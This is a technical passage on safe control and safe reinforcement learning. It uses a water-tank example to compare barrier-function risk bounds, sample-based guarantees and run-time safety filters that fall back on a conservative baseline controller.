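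Whether the particle reaches the boundary depends on the ratio of the inward drift to the variance of the noise, as So and colleagues show. If the noise doesn't fade near the boundary and this ratio grows there like γ/h^p with p below 1, the particle can still reach the boundary, even though the inward push becomes infinitely strong. It never does if p is above 1 and γ is positive, or if p = 1 and γ is at least 1/2.

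Low noise near the boundary helps a discrete-time controller much less, because one large disturbance in the middle of the safe set can carry the state past the boundary in a single step. In discrete time, the noise must be too small to carry the state to the boundary from any state the system visits, which is again robust invariance.

### Bounding the risk of a finite run

For a run of T steps, a barrier function can bound the probability of at least one violation. This time let B be a function that is never negative and is at least 1 at every unsafe state, so that a high value means danger. Suppose that from every safe state its expected value rises by at most c in one step:

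E[B(x_next) given everything so far] ≤ B(x) + c.

Mathematicians call a process with this property a c-martingale. Now add the rises still to come and define

M_t = B(x_t) + c(T − t).

The added term shrinks by c at each step, which cancels the largest expected rise in B, so the expected value of M never increases. M is never negative during the run, and a violation makes it at least 1.

Ville's inequality applies to such processes. Consider a gambler who starts with £1, plays games that are fair or worse, never goes into debt, and stops on reaching £100. The gambler's average final holding can't exceed £1, and every success contributes at least £100, so the chance of success is at most 1%. In the same way, M reaches 1 with probability at most its starting value, and

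P(violation within T steps) ≤ B(x_0) + cT.

The condition on B only has to hold at safe states because the calculation can stop at the first violation. Early discrete-time versions assumed an invariant set, and later researchers relaxed this, as *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) recounts.

If c = 0, the bound doesn't depend on T, so it holds for all time. According to *Quantitative Verification of Constrained Occupation Time for Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2026), the first safety certificates based on Ville's inequality were of this kind. With additive Gaussian noise and a bounded safe set, the system eventually leaves the set with probability 1, so a function with c = 0 can't give a useful bound.

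For the tank, let m = 1 − r be the margin and e = x − r the deviation, and choose B = e²/m², which equals 1 at the limit. If the disturbance has mean 0 and variance σ², the expected square of the next deviation is ρ²e² + σ², so the expected value of B rises by at most σ²/m² per step. A run that starts at the set-point starts with B = 0, so its risk is at most σ²T/m². This calculation uses only the mean and variance of the disturbance.

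### What the margin costs

Suppose the operator accepts a 1% risk of overflow over 1,000 steps, with ρ = 0.5, σ = 0.05 and a start at the set-point. If the noise is normal, the deviation is normal too, with a standard deviation of at most σ/√(1 − ρ²), or 0.058. By the union bound, it is enough to limit the risk at each step to 1 in 100,000. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 4.26 standard deviations with that probability, so the margin is 0.246. For a million steps, the margin is 5.61 standard deviations, or 0.324.

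A designer who knows only the variance can use Cantelli's inequality instead of assuming a normal distribution. The inequality bounds the probability that a variable with standard deviation s exceeds its mean by m or more at s²/(s² + m²). Lowering this bound to 1 in 100,000 requires a margin m of about 316 standard deviations.

| What the designer knows about the disturbance | Argument | Margin for 1,000 steps | Margin for 1,000,000 steps |
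|---|---|---|---|
| Size never above 0.1 | Worst case | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 0.05 | Union bound | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.05 | Martingale bound | 15.8 | 500 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.05 | Cantelli's inequality and union bound | 18.3 | 577 |

A tank of height 1 can't have a margin of 15.8, so the designer can't give the guarantee for the cases in the last two rows.

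Most of this extra margin is needed because the distribution is unknown. Suppose the disturbance is a jump of 15.77 about once in 99,500 steps and otherwise a tiny negative constant that keeps the mean at zero. Its standard deviation is 0.05. The chance of a jump in 1,000 steps is 1%, and a jump overfills the tank if the margin is noticeably smaller than 15.77. So no method that uses only the mean and variance can certify a margin much below that. The 2023 paper by Cosner and colleagues contains a sharper martingale bound, which goes back to Harold Kushner. For the tank, this bound is 1 − (1 − σ²/m²)^T and requires a margin of 15.77, so it is almost tight here. The other 2.5 of the 18.3 margin comes from bounding each step separately.

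The union bound is almost exact for normal noise because it overcounts only when one run contains several violations, and after an overflow the next level exceeds the limit with a probability of only about 1%.

That jumping noise is contrived, since its log would look almost constant, but milder versions are plausible. For example, the noise could be normal with standard deviation 0.049, except for a jump of 2.2 about once in 50,000 steps. The overall standard deviation is still 0.05. A log of 10,000 steps has an 82% chance of containing no jump, in which case the noise would look normal. Yet with a margin of 0.25, the risk over 1,000 steps is more than 2%, and widening the margin to 1 hardly reduces it.

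Even a crude limit on the size of the disturbance is more useful than its exact variance. If the designer can rule out disturbances above 1, which is 20 standard deviations, the worst-case margin is 2 and holds for all time.

### How loose a barrier bound can be

The tank is simple enough that a good B is easy to guess. In general an optimiser has to search for one, and the resulting bound can be far above the true risk even when the designer knows the distribution. Laurenti and Lahijanian tested several methods on a random walk, x_next = x + w, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.1. The state starts within 0.25 of zero and has to stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps. The true risk of failure is 1.2%, but the best bound from a polynomial barrier function was about 16%. Raising the polynomial's degree from 12 to 16 made no difference.

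They attribute part of the looseness to c, which has to cover the largest expected rise anywhere in the safe set, even in places the state seldom visits. Their alternative divides the safe set into cells and bounds the probability of moving from each cell to every other. This lowered the bound to 2.5% with cells 0.02 wide, but with cells 0.1 wide the bound was about 25%, worse than the barrier function's. The number of cells also grows with dimension as quickly as in the grids used for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

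The 2024 paper by Cosner and colleagues improves the bound by using more information about the noise. It replaces Ville's inequality with Freedman's, which accounts for the variance and the largest amount by which h can fall below its expected value in one step. Freedman's inequality also works when h has no upper limit, so h can simply be a walking robot's distance from an obstacle.

One of their test systems is h_next = 0.99h + w, where w never exceeds 1 in size and has a standard deviation of at most 1/3. If h starts at 0, a worst-case calculation shows only that h stays above about −63 for 100 steps. Their formula shows that the probability of h falling below −30 in that time is at most 0.04%.

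However, the formula weakens quickly as the run gets longer. For 400 steps and the same limit of −30, it gives a bound of 97.5%, because it multiplies the distance to the limit by 0.99^400, or about 0.02. The argument is loose, since applying Freedman's inequality to each of the 400 steps separately and adding the results gives less than one in a trillion. Bounding the steps separately is not always better, though. The martingale bound was tighter when only the variance of the tank's noise was known.

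### Probabilistic barrier functions

The probabilistic barrier functions of Mestres, Werner and colleagues require the barrier condition on each action to hold with a chosen probability:

P(h(x_next) ≥ αh(x)) ≥ 1 − δ,

where h is again positive inside the safe set. If the disturbances are independent, a run of T steps is safe with probability at least (1 − δ)^T. For a 1% risk over 1,000 steps, δ has to be about 0.00001.

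Earlier martingale conditions used only the expected value of h at the next step, but this condition can use more information about the distribution. If the designer knows the mean and variance of h(x_next) − αh(x), then by Cantelli's inequality the condition holds when the mean is at least √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations above zero. If the designer knows only the mean and an upper limit on that quantity, Markov's inequality gives a weaker bound. If the designer has samples instead of known moments, the guarantee includes both the probability that the run is safe and the probability that the samples were representative.

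Noise can also lower the expected value of h below its value at the expected position. In a corridor with h = 0.25 − y², where y is the sideways position, noise with variance σ² lowers it by σ². A filter that evaluates h only at the expected position misses this reduction, and the 2023 paper by Cosner and colleagues adds a correction for it.

Checking every state separately requires a larger margin. At the rim of the tank, the policy with ρ = 0.5 moves the expected level down by half the margin, and only this half can absorb the next disturbance. The margin for normal noise then rises from 0.25 to 0.43, even with α = 0, the least demanding choice. If only the variance is known, it rises from 15.8 to 31.6. Mestres, Werner and colleagues also identify the missing information about the whole trajectory as a source of conservatism.

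The tests used a simulated four-legged robot in a corridor, with 400 runs for each method and δ = 0.1. Over 20 steps, this δ guarantees only a 12% chance of a safe run, but the observed rate was far higher. As the noise increased, the Markov filter had no permitted action left at a standard deviation of 0.03, the Cantelli filter at 0.16, and the earlier martingale filter at 0.25. The martingale filter tolerated the most noise but did not meet the safety level that the others met.

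A filter built from 5,000 steps recorded on a real robot, on a course with a slippery, slanted ramp, kept the robot safe in 4 of 5 runs. A filter that ignored the disturbance consistently failed. These runs show that the first filter helps, but five are too few to establish a failure rate.

### Sets of plausible distributions

A designer who knows more than the variance of the noise but less than its full distribution may have a set of distributions that all fit the evidence, called an ambiguity set. Yang (2017), in *A Dynamic Game Approach to Distributionally Robust Safety Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, treats the problem as a game between the controller and an opponent. At each step, the controller chooses an action, and the opponent sees it and then chooses the distribution of the next disturbance from the set. The controller tries to maximise the probability of staying safe,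 while the opponent tries to minimise it. The opponent can choose a new distribution at every step, but Yang assumes that disturbances at different steps are independent.

A moment set contains every distribution with a given mean and variance, often with a limit on the possible values. The opponent can choose from infinitely many distributions, but Yang converts the problem into a form that existing algorithms can solve. For the tank, the rare jump of 15.77 is close to the opponent's best choice when only the mean and variance are fixed. A moment set is therefore most useful when the designer can also limit the size of the disturbance.

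A Wasserstein set contains every distribution within a chosen distance, the radius, of the recorded samples. In the usual version (order 1), the distance between two distributions is the amount of probability that must move to turn one into the other, multiplied by how far it moves. A radius of 0.001 therefore allows a probability of 1 in 100,000 to move by 100. In the order 2 version, the distance is the root mean square of the movement, and the same radius allows that probability to move by only about 0.3. For rare failures, the choice of order can therefore matter more than the radius.

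The radius also has to be large enough to include the true distribution. For a disturbance with d > 2 components, the typical distance between N samples and the distribution they were drawn from shrinks roughly as N^(−1/d). With six components, halving the radius takes about 64 times as many samples.

### Guarantees from samples alone

The scenario approach chooses a design that works for every recorded sample, then bounds the chance that the design fails on a new one. In the corridor simulation of Mestres, Werner and colleagues, it needed 113 samples, while a method that estimates an average needed 3,252. But it took about 80 milliseconds per decision, and the other methods took less than 4. To meet the tank's target of a 1% chance of failure over 1,000 steps, with 99% confidence, the scenario approach would need more than a million samples if applied step by step.

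Treating a whole run as one sample reduces the number of samples needed. Suppose the operator records 99 independent runs of 1,000 steps at a low set-point and notes the largest upward deviation in each. In the linear tank, the deviations don't depend on the set-point, so the recorded values also apply at a higher one. The operator sets the margin to the largest of the 99 values. If a new run comes from the same source, each of the 100 runs is equally likely to have the largest deviation, so the new one exceeds the margin with probability at most 1%.

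This is the reasoning behind conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a limit for the next one. It doesn't assume a distribution, variance or bound for the noise. For normal noise the margin would typically be close to 0.25, so in this case 99 recorded runs can replace the assumption of normality.

The 1% is an average over the possible logs as well as the new run, so an unlucky log can give a margin that is too small. An operator who wants 99% confidence that the risk is at most 1% needs 459 runs, because 0.99^459 is just below 0.01. For a risk of one in a million, even the average guarantee requires 999,999 runs.

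The runs must also be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy this. Lavaei notes that scenario methods may need millions of independent trajectories, which a simulator can supply more easily than a real machine. His own method accepts data in which each step depends on the previous one. It uses only upper limits on the mean and variance of the noise, but assumes that the noise is independent from step to step.

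### Heavy tails, persistent noise and changing conditions

A distribution has a heavy tail if large values become rare much more slowly than under a normal distribution. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom is an example. With the same standard deviation of 0.05, it requires a margin of about 1.4 for 1,000 steps, compared with 0.25 for normal noise. For a million steps, the margins are about 14 and 0.32. A designer who measures the variance correctly but assumes the noise is normal can therefore choose a margin more than 40 times too small. Some heavy-tailed distributions have no finite variance, and for these Cantelli's inequality gives no bound.

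The 99-run method remains valid under heavy tails, although its margin becomes larger and varies more from one log to another.

Persistent noise causes a different error. Suppose each disturbance is normal with standard deviation 0.05 but has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before it. The standard deviation of the tank's deviation then rises from 0.058 to 0.094. The union bound still holds, and with the new figure it gives a margin of 0.40. But an operator who keeps the old margin of 0.246 should expect about four violations in 1,000 steps, rather than the 0.01 originally calculated.

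Correlation also makes a log less informative. For estimating the mean, 10,000 readings with this correlation are about as useful as 530 independent ones.

The martingale bound can hold under some kinds of dependence between the noise and earlier events. The conditions in the 2024 paper by Cosner and colleagues limit the mean and variance of the next value of h given the past, so the noise can become stronger or weaker in response to earlier events as long as it stays within those limits. The persistent noise above breaks the condition for the tank because a strong upward push makes another one likely. Sometimes the designer can fix this by adding the current wind to the state, so that only its unpredictable changes count as noise.

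The 99-run method allows any correlation within a run, but not between runs. If the operator records all 99 runs on the same calm afternoon, the runs provide only one sample of the weather.

An error in the assumed variance weakens the guarantee much more when the margin is small. If the standard deviation of normal noise rises from 0.05 to 0.06, the risk at a margin of 0.246 rises from 1% to about 17% over 1,000 steps. At a margin of 15.8, the variance-only bound on the risk rises from 1% to 1.4%, but that margin is far too large to be practical.

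Ambiguity sets offer intermediate protection, provided the new distribution is still in the set. For a margin taken from past runs, the added risk is at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of whole runs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If that distance is 0.05, a 1% risk can rise to 6%. The operator can't determine this distance from the old log, so they have to bound it from knowledge of the system or collect new data after the conditions change.

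## How does a conservative baseline protect an agent while it acts and learns?

The margins calculated so far are for policies the designer knows in advance. A learning policy changes with every update and sometimes tries actions at random, so nobody can calculate its margin beforehand. A safety filter therefore checks each action instead of the policy. If an action could lead to a state from which the baseline cannot keep the system safe, the machine runs the baseline instead.

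### The check before each action

The filter needs a set R of recoverable states. R lies inside the safe set, and the baseline keeps the system in R whatever disturbance occurs within the bound, which makes R a robust invariant set. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The learning policy observes the state x and proposes an action u.
2. The filter predicts every state that u could lead to under the allowed disturbances.
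3. If all of these states are in R, the machine executes u.
4. Otherwise, the machine executes the baseline's action.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the state is in R at some step. The filter passes u only if the next state will be in R for every allowed disturbance. If the filter rejects u, the baseline's action keeps the state in R by the definition of R. So a system that starts in R stays there as long as the disturbances stay within their bound. The proof uses no property of the learning policy, so it holds even if the policy is untrained, random or adversarial.

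In the tank with W = 0.1, the baseline could be the set-point policy with r = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5. From a full tank it drains 0.25, so the next level is at most 0.85, and the worst case from any lower level is lower. Every level up to 1 is therefore recoverable. The filter passes an action if x + u + 0.1 ≤ 1, so a policy can aim for 0.9, with a margin of 0.1. An unfiltered set-point policy with ρ = 0.5 needs a margin of 0.2 because successive disturbances add up. The filter checks each action from the current measured level, so its margin only has to cover one disturbance.

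How much the operator gains also depends on what replaces a rejected action. Suppose the tank is at 0.95 and the policy has r = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5. Its action would bring the level to 0.925 before the next disturbance, which is too high. The baseline would drain the tank to 0.725, but a filter that substitutes the permitted action closest to the proposed one would drain it only to 0.9. The induction also works for this filter, because the proof uses the baseline only to show that at least one permitted action exists.

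### From Simplex to predictive filters

The idea comes from the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller that can't be fully verified with a simple, verified fallback. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the unverified controller can be a neural network, complex software or a human pilot. In Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground, the fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

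Some Simplex designs decide when to switch from the state alone, without checking the proposed action. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common rule that shrinks the recoverable set by the furthest the state can move in one time step and switches to the baseline outside the smaller set. If the pump can add at most 0.1 per step, the tank can rise by 0.2, so the baseline takes over above 0.8. At 0.85 it takes over even if the policy proposes to add nothing, which the condition x + u ≤ 0.9 would permit.

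Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that, in the traditional architecture, the baseline then stays in control permanently. The tank would stay near 0.5 until someone intervened. Their version returns control to the neural network once it is safe to do so, and retrains the network to correct the behaviour that caused the switch. They applied it to a rover crossing a field of obstacles and to an artificial pancreas, among other systems.

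*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applied run-time checks, called shields, to learning agents whose safety rules are written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as "the valve never opens before the pump has stopped". An algorithm builds the shield from these rules and a simplified model of the environment. The shield does not depend on how the learning algorithm works, but it needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which states.

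Both approaches need the recoverable set in advance, and that set is hard to compute for a machine with many state variables. A predictive safety filter needs only a small invariant set in advance. At run time, before passing an action, it searches for a backup plan that leads from the resulting state to the small set without breaking a constraint. This works because, as *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) states, the system can be kept within the set of states from which a backup controller safely reaches an invariant set within a fixed time. That set contains the original invariant set.

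In the tank, suppose the designer has proved only that the baseline keeps the level below 0.75 if it starts no higher than 0.75. A one-step filter must then require x + u ≤ 0.65, which is worse than using a set-point of 0.8 with no filter. But under the baseline, the worst-case level falls from 1 to 0.85, then 0.775, then 0.7375. A filter that predicts three further steps can therefore certify every level up to 1, so the condition is again x + u ≤ 0.9.

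*A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) extends this search by storing the last plan the filter found. If the filter finds no new plan, it follows the rest of the stored one, which ends in the small invariant set. The system therefore always has a valid plan, either a new one or the remainder of an old one, so the induction is over plans instead of states. Under uncertainty, the true state drifts away from the plan, so the filter tightens the constraints to make room for a tube that contains the state with a chosen probability. For bounded disturbances, *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022) constructs a feedback rule that satisfies the constraints for N steps under every allowed disturbance and returns the system to the safe region by the end of those steps. The filter can then use the same rule again.

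The search has to be run at every step. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that it is an easily solved quadratic program if the dynamics and constraints are linear, but a non-convex problem if the dynamics are nonlinear. Model predictive shielding takes less computation because it skips the search and instead simulates one fixed backup policy and checks where the system ends up.

### What the baseline must be able to do

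The induction depends on four properties of the baseline. One is that it must keep R invariant under the disturbances the machine is subject to. If pushes on the tank reach 0.15 instead of 0.1, an action the filter allows at x + u = 0.9 can raise the level to 1.05.

R must also cover every state that a permitted action can lead to, including states the baseline would never enter on its own. But the baseline doesn't have to be safe everywhere. In *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024) criticise methods that assume a known safe action in every state, because even a Formula 1 driver has none at 100 km/h one metre from a brick wall. A filter has to keep the car from reaching that state.

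The baseline has to do all this with the real actuators, so the tank again needs a pump that can drain at least W per step.

Finally, the baseline has to take over in time. If its action takes effect one step late, two pushes can arrive before it responds, so the tank's margin doubles to 0.2. A drone approaching a wall at 2 m/s travels 0.2 m during a 0.1-second delay, so the filter has to add at least that much to the stopping distance.

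### Fallbacks for random disturbances

When the noise is normally distributed, the check cannot rule out every violation, so Okawa and colleagues require the state to satisfy its constraints with probability at least η at every step. They assume a known linear approximation of the dynamics, a known bound on its error, and a known mean and variance for the noise. If the state is safe and the predicted next state has enough margin from the constraint boundary, the policy may explore. If the state is safe but that margin is too small, the system applies a "stay" input that keeps the next state safe with high probability. If the state has left the safe set, the system applies a series of "back" inputs that return it within τ steps with probability at least ξ.

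The same calculation determines how much the policy can explore. Suppose η = 0.99, the noise on the tank has a standard deviation of 0.05, and a "back" input almost always works within one step. The policy may then explore whenever its intended next level is at most 1 − 2.33 × 0.05, or about 0.88. It can add exploration noise with a standard deviation of about 0.04 if it aims for 0.85, or about 0.07 if it aims for 0.8.

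A total risk of 1% over 1,000 steps requires η = 0.99999, which raises the margin from 0.12 to 0.21, compared with 0.25 for the unfiltered policy. The recovery must also be very reliable, since ξ has to exceed η^(1/T), which is already above 99.998% for η = 0.99 and T = 1,000.

The bound on the model error must hold over all states and actions. If the true tank follows x_next = 1.02x + u + w, the error 0.02x is unbounded over all x, although it is small at every level the tank can physically have. Okawa and colleagues give conditions for constructing the conservative inputs, whereas many other methods assume a safe policy is already available.

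In the 2024 paper, Wachi and colleagues require less of their conservative policy. It must keep the state from changing much in one step, but it doesn't have to be safe. Their example is a car driving at a low constant speed. Under any other policy, the state may move further, by an amount at most proportional to how much that policy's action differs from the conservative one. The agent learns from yes-or-no feedback which state-action pairs are safe. It then combines the limit on movement with a smoothness assumption to estimate how unsafe the rest of the run could become.

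In the tank, the conservative policy could be to do nothing, because the level then moves by at most 0.1 per step. From a level of 0.5, this limit alone rules out an overflow for five steps, but not for six. A limit on movement therefore protects a short run better than a long one. A baseline that steers the level back towards the middle doesn't have this problem. Assuming such a limit also excludes normally distributed noise, which can be arbitrarily large.

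Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, allow noise of any shape that enters the dynamics in any way. To choose when to switch to the baseline, their filter simulates many runs for each candidate moment, following the high-performance policy until then and the baseline afterwards. It counts the runs that break the constraint, fail to reach the baseline's invariant set, or only narrowly succeed. From this count it calculates an upper confidence limit on the risk, and it chooses the latest moment for which that limit is acceptable.

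Counting narrow successes as failures protects against errors in the simulated noise. The guarantee covers every true distribution that results from moving each simulated noise sequence by no more than a chosen radius. These distributions form a Wasserstein set of order infinity. Because even a tiny part of the probability can't move further than the radius, the set excludes distributions with gusts much larger than any in the simulation, even if those gusts are extremely rare.

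In simulation, the filter guided a vehicle past two obstacles from 24 of 25 starting points, while four alternatives each succeeded from one to seven of those points. For two of the alternatives, the failures include cases where the solver found no solution. Each decision took about 0.02 seconds.

However, the guarantee applies to each call of the filter separately. The filter may accept a plan with a risk of up to ε at one call, then postpone the switch at the next and accept the same risk again. The total risk can therefore exceed ε. With ε = 0.5, 22 of 25 runs failed. Cherenson and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty compounds, and suggest lowering the permitted risk over time to limit the total, which makes the filter more conservative.

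*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a budget to keep the risk of violation from compounding. The run starts with a permitted probability of violation, and each action divides what is left among the possible next states. Every next state must receive at least the smallest risk achievable from it, and the expected budget after the action must not exceed the current one. The transition probabilities are unknown, so the shield estimates a range for each from samples and uses the worst values.

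Suppose the remaining budget is 1%, and an action leads either to a harmless state or to one from which the risk is at least 5%. If the samples show only that the second outcome has a probability between 5% and 25%, the worst-case risk is 1.25% and the shield blocks the action. If more samples narrow the range to 8–12%, the worst-case risk is 0.6%, so the shield permits the action and 0.4% remains for later.

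Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, for the estimated model, the shield permits exactly the safe policies. More data therefore makes the shield less restrictive without weakening the safety guarantee, which holds at a stated confidence level. They also show that shields built from single best estimates of the probabilities can violate safety. Their shield needs a finite description of the states relevant to safety, so the states of a continuous system like the tank would first have to be divided into cells.

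### Estimating the disturbance during operation

A filter that allows for the worst disturbance at every step intervenes even when the disturbance is small. With an exact gauge, the tank's operator can calculate the last push as w = x_next − x − u. If pushes change by at most 0.02 per step and the last one was 0.03, the next is at most 0.05, so the filter can permit x + u ≤ 0.95 instead of 0.9. The baseline must still handle pushes of 0.1, because the disturbance may grow later. If the pushes are independent, the last one doesn't help predict the next, and the limit stays at 0.9.

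A disturbance observer makes this estimate in continuous time. It predicts the state from the nominal model, compares the prediction with the measurement and attributes the difference to one combined disturbance. In *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning Using Disturbance-Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2022) add the estimate and a margin for its error to a barrier condition. They assume the disturbance is a function of the state, with known limits on its size at one point and on how fast it varies. The error bound then shrinks to zero as the observer samples more often, although sensor noise limits this in practice. They found the calculated bound quite conservative and suggest replacing it with a tighter one from simulations, although this gives up part of the proof.

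They compared their filter with one that learns the disturbance from data by Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that also estimates its own uncertainty. On a simulated wheeled robot, their filter had no violations in 200 training episodes, while the learned filter had a violation rate of 12% in the first 50. A simulated quadrotor was harder:

| Training episodes | Observer | Gaussian process | Gaussian process, pre-trained policy |
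|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | 15.8% | 91.4% | 30.8% |
| 501–1,000 | 2.6% | 79.6% | 22.8% |
| 1,001–1,500 | 0.2% | 59.8% | 20.0% |
| 1,501–2,000 | 0.0% | 40.4% | 7.8% |

The theory guarantees zero violations throughout. However, Cheng and colleagues explain that they chose the quadrotor's barrier function for a model without disturbances or thrust limits, so the guarantee no longer applies. An accurate wind estimate helps little if the rotors can't produce the required correction. They also point out that the rival method calculates its error bound incorrectly, so the comparison partly reflects that mistake.

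Kalaria, Lin and Dolan (2024), in *Disturbance Observer-based Control Barrier Functions with Residual Model Learning*, combine a neural network that learns the model's lasting errors with an observer that tracks fast changes such as wind. They trained a small racing car to drive back and forth past a hazard for ten minutes. Without a filter, it violated the constraints for an average of 146.1 time steps per trip. The learned model alone reduced this to 7.33, the observer alone to 2.60, and both together to 2.07. The filtered cars were also faster, taking about 3.4 seconds per trip compared with 5.4. The remaining violations may be partly because the barrier condition uses the estimated disturbance without a margin for error in the estimate, unlike that of Cheng and colleagues.

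The drone study *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* predicts a range for the disturbance instead of a single value. A regression model uses recent states, actions and disturbances to predict the disturbance's mean and standard deviation over the next few steps, and the filter allows for three standard deviations on either side of the mean. The filter then computes the states the drone could reach, using zonotopes, which are symmetric flat-sided shapes that a computer can add together quickly. An action passes if the reachable states contain no obstacle and the drone could return from all of them to its present state.

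The researchers flew a small quadrotor through a narrowing artificial canyon, five times with this filter using a learned disturbance range and five times with a fixed worst-case range. On average, the filter judged 25% of actions safe with the fixed range and 63% with the learned range. These percentages show how often the filter intervened and do not measure the drone's safety. Even if the disturbance is normally distributed and the prediction is exact, a given component falls outside three standard deviations about once in 370 steps, or about every seven seconds at 50 steps per second. The researchers also say that the method does not cover a sudden push by a person. The learning policy was trained to imitate the fallback controller, so it probably proposed fewer dangerous actions than a policy that explores for reward.

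### When nobody has verified the baseline

The fallback in the drone study was a standard linear controller designed for undisturbed flight, and the study allows replacement actions that have merely worked well in practice. Cherenson and colleagues verified a baseline for their simple vehicle but designed the fallbacks for a simulated racing car and an F-16 by hand. Even so, with the filter the car completed 92% of its half laps instead of 76%, at almost the same speed, and the F-16 flew through a canyon safely in 88% of runs instead of 40%. These are measured success rates rather than guarantees, because the theorem requires a baseline that keeps a known set invariant with high probability, and nobody had shown that either fallback does.

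*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes two approaches to using a conservative baseline. One requires verifying the baseline and the logic that switches to it, while the other makes no assumptions about the baseline. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, take the second approach and prove that checks at run time can replace advance verification of the baseline. They apply their architecture to neural networks that prevent collisions in groups of simulated F-16s but occasionally issue unsafe commands.

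The system stores the last plan that passed the safety check. If the baseline proposes a bad plan, the check rejects it and the system continues with the stored one. A mistake by the baseline therefore doesn't cause an accident, but an error in the model used for the check can. In the tank, a check that assumes W = 0.1 would approve plans that are unsafe under pushes of 0.15, regardless of how those plans were generated.

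Predictive filters have a related weakness. A small deviation from the model can take the system to a state where the filter finds no plan and its guarantee no longer applies. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second planning problem that permits constraint violations but penalizes them. This problem always has a solution, and following that solution brings the system back towards states where the original filter works.

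### Stalled tasks and distorted learning

A filter can keep a system safe by preventing it from doing anything useful. When Cherenson and colleagues lowered the permitted risk to ε = 0.01, the vehicle ran under the baseline the whole time and never reached the goal. Their formulas suggest that the cause was too few simulated runs, rather than danger. At this setting, the runs had to show that the failure probability was below about 0.5%. With 1,000 runs for each of 50 switching times, they could only show that it was below 0.85%, even if none failed, so the filter could never have approved an action from the high-performance policy. It would have needed at least about 1,700 runs per switching time.

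Other interventions are unnecessary because, as *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) points out, such filters often check whether the backup manoeuvre is feasible, not whether the original policy would have remained safe. For example, the vehicle in that simulation couldn't drive slower than 9 m/s or turn faster than 45 degrees per second, and its baseline was to circle. Its smallest circle is about 23 m across, so a filter with this baseline would keep it out of a long passage 20 m wide, even though driving straight through might be safe. A better-matched baseline, such as following the passage, would solve the problem without weakening the safety requirement.

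Interventions also change the data from which the agent learns. Suppose the policy proposes to add 0.3 to a tank at 0.9, the filter reduces this to 0, and the tank earns a high reward. If the learning algorithm records the proposed action, it wrongly attributes the reward to adding 0.3 to a nearly full tank. Cheng et al. and Kalaria et al. both record the executed action instead. Cheng et al. expect this to favour policies that seldom need the filter, but they don't guarantee it. An operator who later removes the filter therefore needs separate evidence that the policy is safe without it.

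In the drone study, the agent skips its training step whenever the filter rejects an action. With the fixed disturbance range, it skipped about three quarters of its training steps in the canyon, where flying was hardest. Kalaria and colleagues warn that an overly conservative filter prevents the policy from becoming agile.

Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri (2025) argue in *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based Reinforcement Learning* that occasional violations, if penalised, help an agent to distinguish safe from unsafe behaviour. Allowing violations may be acceptable in a simulator or where a violation does little harm, but it defeats the purpose of a filter on a machine that a single violation can destroy. Filtering does not always slow learning down. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, the shielded agents learned better than the unshielded ones in most experiments.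 The filtered racing car of Kalaria and colleagues also found a faster route than the unfiltered one in the same ten minutes.

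## How much slack must the baseline have for learning to proceed safely?

A safety filter protects a machine one action at a time, but many learning algorithms instead limit the expected cost of a whole episode. These algorithms need a baseline with slack, meaning that its expected cost is below the limit. The slack has to cover the uncertainty in cost that comes from changing the policy. A policy optimised in the nominal model is therefore a poor starting point, because its expected cost is usually exactly at the limit.

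### Mixing the baseline with an unknown policy

Suppose that at the start of each episode the operator runs a new, unknown policy with probability p and the baseline otherwise. Let b be the baseline's expected cost per episode, d the limit, and C the most that the new policy could cost. The expected cost is then at most (1 − p)b + pC, which stays within d if

p ≤ (d − b)/(C − b).

If b = d, the exploring share p must be zero.

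Suppose an episode for the tank lasts 100 steps, the cost is the number of steps spent above the limit, and d = 5. If we know nothing about the new policy, C is 100. A baseline with an expected cost of 1 then allows exploration in 4/99, or about 4%, of episodes.

The baseline gets its slack by keeping a larger margin. The following figures are for ρ = 0.5 and normal noise with standard deviation 0.05, ignoring the first few steps of each episode:

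| Margin | Baseline's expected cost | Slack | Share of episodes that can explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.095 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.101 | 4 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 0.134 | 1 | 4 | 4.0% |
| 0.246 | 0.001 | 5.0 | 5.0% |

Increasing the margin soon adds little room for exploration. Raising it from 0.095 to 0.134 makes room for 4% exploration. Raising it further to 0.246 lowers the tank level by almost three times as much as the first increase did, but adds only one percentage point of exploration.

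Learning about the new policy's cost helps much more. With a baseline slack of 4, the new policy can run in 21% of episodes if data show that its cost is at most 20, and in 80% if they show that it is at most 6. If they show that it is at most 5, the new policy can run in every episode, without the baseline.

The calculation works only if the random choice covers a whole episode. If the policy explores on random steps instead, one bad action could ruin the rest of the episode. To keep 96% of episodes free of exploration, the policy can explore on only about one step in 2,400.

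Because mixing limits only the average cost, it suits a tank that spills a little water better than a drone that can crash once.

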